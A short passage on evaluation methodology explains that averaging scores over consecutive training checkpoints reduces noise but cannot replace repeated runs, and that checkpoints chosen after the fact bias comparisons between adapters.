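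Averaging scores over nearby checkpoints reduces noise. In one of Wang's examples, with 500 software tasks, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But checkpoints from one run share its seed, so they can't replace repeated runs. The researcher should also choose the checkpoints in advance, because picking each adapter's best checkpoint favours the adapter with the noisiest scores.
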